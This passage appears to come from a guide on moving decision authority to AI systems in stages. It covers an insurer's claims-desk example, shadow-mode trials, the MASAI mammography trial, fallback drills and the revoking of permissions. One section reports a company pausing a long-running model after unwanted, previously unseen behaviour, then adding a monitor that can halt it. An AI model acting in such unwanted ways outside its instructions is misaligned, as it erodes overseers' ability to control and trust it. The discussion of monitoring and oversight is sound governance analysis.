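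The argument is persuasive about the present approvals but less so about careful ones. On the desk's figures, careful approval leaves fewer outcomes wrong than either the system or the clerks would alone, and an insurer that refused to combine them would lose this benefit. Zerilli and colleagues would reply that the 70% catch rate won't last, because clerks will relax once they see that the system is right 19 times in 20. They consider deliberate test errors promising but want more research. The insurer can therefore try careful approval, provided it keeps inserting test errors and acts when the catch rate falls.

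Skilled clerks are needed as a fallback, but the present approvals don't keep them ready to take over, because a clerk who approves a claim in ten seconds gets no practice at deciding one. It would be more useful to give clerks a random 5% of the small claims to decide from scratch. This would cost $33,000 a year, much less than the present approvals, and would also provide a current measure of the clerks' error rate.

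### Moving authority in stages

Even a well-supported decision can fail in practice, so moving authority in stages is safer. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* advises hospitals to measure how well the existing arrangement works and to set criteria for success, suspension and stopping before they begin. If the system's advice could affect treatment, the paper then recommends testing it in "shadow mode", followed by a limited pilot.

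In shadow mode, a system processes real cases alongside the people doing the work, but nobody acts on its output. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that live cases can reveal problems that past data miss, such as an unusual mix of patients or differences in how staff take images. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a study in Britain's National Health Service in which researchers hid the AI's results from doctors and examined them later. They used what they learned to configure the system and prepare its safety case.

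Shadow mode can't show how people will react to a system's output, because nobody sees that output. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review, reports that the method has no agreed standard. The review also found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire systems in routine use.

The insurer could transfer the windscreen claims in three stages. Careful checking of claims this size is worthwhile only if the system's error rate is above about 3.3%, so the trial has to show a lower rate.

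1. **Without effect.** Clerks decide 300 windscreen claims without seeing the system's answer, and an assessor establishes the right outcome for each. The trial continues if the system gets no more than four wrong. A system with a true error rate of 3.3% would have only about a 3% chance of passing.
2. **On a limited share.** For three months, the system settles a random quarter of these claims, about 100 a month, and the assessor checks them all. The insurer stops the trial after three errors in a month or one case of serious harm.
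3. **On all of them.** The system settles every windscreen claim except a small random sample that clerks still decide from scratch.

If the system has the expected error rate of 0.5%, the stopping rule in the second stage would stop it about once in 60 months. At 3.3%, the rule would stop it in two months out of three.

The insurer can test careful approval in a similar way, although this change strengthens the clerks' role. Over the last six months of 2027, clerks spend ten minutes on each claim in a random quarter of the larger claims. These 5,000 claims include 100 seeded errors, and an assessor checks every change the clerks make. If the clerks catch at least 62 of the seeded errors, the 95% interval for their catch rate lies entirely above the turning point of 51%.

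### The MASAI trial

The best-documented example of such a transfer is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each woman's breast X-rays. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to one with AI support.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how AI and radiologists divided the reading of screening examinations. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI replaced the second reading for about 92% of women, but a radiologist still looked at every examination and made the final decision on whether to recall the woman for further tests. For scores of 8 or more, the software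 also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists looked at the images without these marks first.

The researchers had planned to analyze safety once 80,000 women had enrolled. They could have halted the trial if AI-supported screening had detected only 3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of the usual 5. They also monitored the recall rate, since a fall could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers. The detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. As *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, that difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers presented it as evidence that detection had not declined.

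The trial also had a fallback in regular use, which was the ordinary procedure without AI. Examinations went through it when the AI failed to produce a score, as happened for 306 of 39,996 women. Radiologists kept practising without AI because they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers and readings for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main result, the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

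| Measure | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found more cancers. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, partly because the AI would reduce the workload. The top of the confidence interval is just under that limit of 1.20, so the trial met its own standard, but it did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

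Finding some of the additional cancers may also have a downside. Radiologists found 68 in situ cancers (those that have not spread into surrounding tissue) with AI and 45 without it. Some cancers of this type never become dangerous, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. But about half of the increase was in high-grade cancers, which are more likely to become dangerous.

The results don't justify removing the remaining radiologist, because the trial compared one reader with two and never tested having none. In the safety analysis, radiologists found only six cancers among 30,464 examinations with scores from 1 to 7, or about one for every 5,000 readings. If the AI had cleared these examinations alone, those six women might have gone home without a diagnosis. A hospital that wanted to let the AI do this would need a separate trial.

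The trial also took place at one reading centre, with mostly experienced radiologists, one type of X-ray machine and one version of the AI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. The two versions did about equally well on interval cancers. The newer version may be better, but a hospital that installs it is no longer using the system MASAI tested. Lång and colleagues also warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely on AI too much over time.

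*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study that gave the same kind of software a different role. Two radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's results, and if the AI's score passed a set threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. This did better than conventional reading. It doesn't reduce the number of readings, but it keeps the AI from influencing the radiologists' first judgement. The claims desk could try something similar by having clerks decide without a recommendation and sending cases to an assessor when the system disagrees. The benefit would depend on how often clerks and the system make the same mistake.

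### Withdrawing authority and returning part of it

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew a system's authority and later returned part of it. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model designed to work alone for long periods, but paused access after the model behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests had not revealed. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to follow instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole course of the work and can pause it. It also made the model's actions easier for users to inspect.

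OpenAI then reran a small set of earlier tasks with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI restored limited internal access and continued to monitor the model.

The sequence is sensible because OpenAI changed the safeguards before returning any authority and did not return it all at once. The evidence that the safeguards were sufficient is weaker. OpenAI chose the tests and judged the results itself, and the tasks came from failures it already knew about. The model had been back in use for only several weeks when OpenAI published the account. An insurer that suspended its system for misreading storm claims should test it on new storm claims as well as the ones that led to the suspension.

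### How changes fail

Managers may cut staff before a trial ends, because the expected savings are already in the budget. In MASAI, radiologists did 79% more readings without AI than with it. A hospital that had cut its staff to match the lower workload could not easily go back to having two radiologists read each scan if the AI failed. Early cuts also distort the trial. If clerks leave halfway through, the rest have less time per claim and catch fewer errors, so the system looks better by comparison. The insurer should keep its staff until the trial is over and the fallback has worked in a drill.

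A fallback plan that nobody has tested may not work. The plan in the old register entry was for clerks to take back 5,000 small claims a month, which would take 1,250 hours at 15 minutes a claim. The clerks had only about 830 paid hours a month for all their work, so they could not have carried out the plan without outside help. If the system stopped altogether, handling all the desk's claims would take about 2,080 hours a month. A one-day drill would have revealed the shortage. It would also show whether clerks can still open the files when the software is down, and which claims they should decide first.

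A system can also keep its permissions after it loses its authority. Suppose the insurer decides that only clerks may refuse small claims, and Hallam updates the register. If nobody changes the system's login, it can still send refusals, and a scheduled task may keep sending them overnight. *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines*, a proposed design for connecting AI to medical records, calls for early tests of whether permissions end when someone revokes them or they expire, followed by exercises in recovering from failures, including failures of the software that checks identities. The insurer can run a simple version of the permissions test by instructing the system to refuse a test claim and checking that no refusal goes out. It should also decide what happens to claims the system was still processing when its authority ended.

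A stopping rule can fail because the person applying it wants the project to succeed. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's health, recommends suspending a system when necessary data are missing or it performs outside predefined limits. At the claims desk, someone outside the project should have the power to enforce such rules, and the software can apply the simplest ones automatically.

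### The new register entry

Suppose clerks in the trial of careful approval catch 70 of the 100 seeded errors and wrongly change 48 of 4,750 correct recommendations, about 1%. The insurer then adopts careful approval for all larger claims from 1 January 2028, the day after the old authority expires. Small claims and the windscreen trial have separate entries.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to pay a claim of $500 or more, and how much |
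| System's authority | It recommends an outcome but can't release a payment or refusal until a clerk approves. The test team confirmed this with ten test claims |
| Human step | A clerk spends about ten minutes with the file, then approves or changes the outcome |
| Purpose of the human step | To correct wrong recommendations before they reach the customer |
| Evidence | The system errs on 5% of claims. Clerks caught 70 of 100 seeded errors (95% interval about 60% to 79%) and spoiled 1% of correct recommendations |
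| Assumptions | An error costs $1,000 on average. Clerks remain as careful as they were in the trial |
| Cost | $320,000 a year, or about 6,700 hours of clerks' time |
| Accountable owner | Ruth Hallam, head of claims, who can hire staff, refuse updates and switch the system off |
| Approved by | Peter Lindqvist, chief operating officer, after reading the risk department's report |
| Triggers | Clerks catch fewer than 62 of 100 seeded errors or spoil more than 2% of correct recommendations. The system's error rate falls below 2.5% or rises above 8.3%. The supplier changes the model |
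| Fallback | Clerks decide urgent claims first, and an outside firm supplies up to 1,550 hours a month. The desk holds a drill every quarter |
| Next review | By 30 June 2028 |
| Expiry date | 30 September 2028 |

The clerks may have done better in the trial than they would in ordinary work, because they knew the insurer was watching them. The insurer should therefore repeat the seeded test in the first three months of ordinary work instead of waiting for the June review. If the 70% figure holds, the insurer should also reconsider the $500 limit at that review, because careful approval would save more than it costs on any claim above $314.
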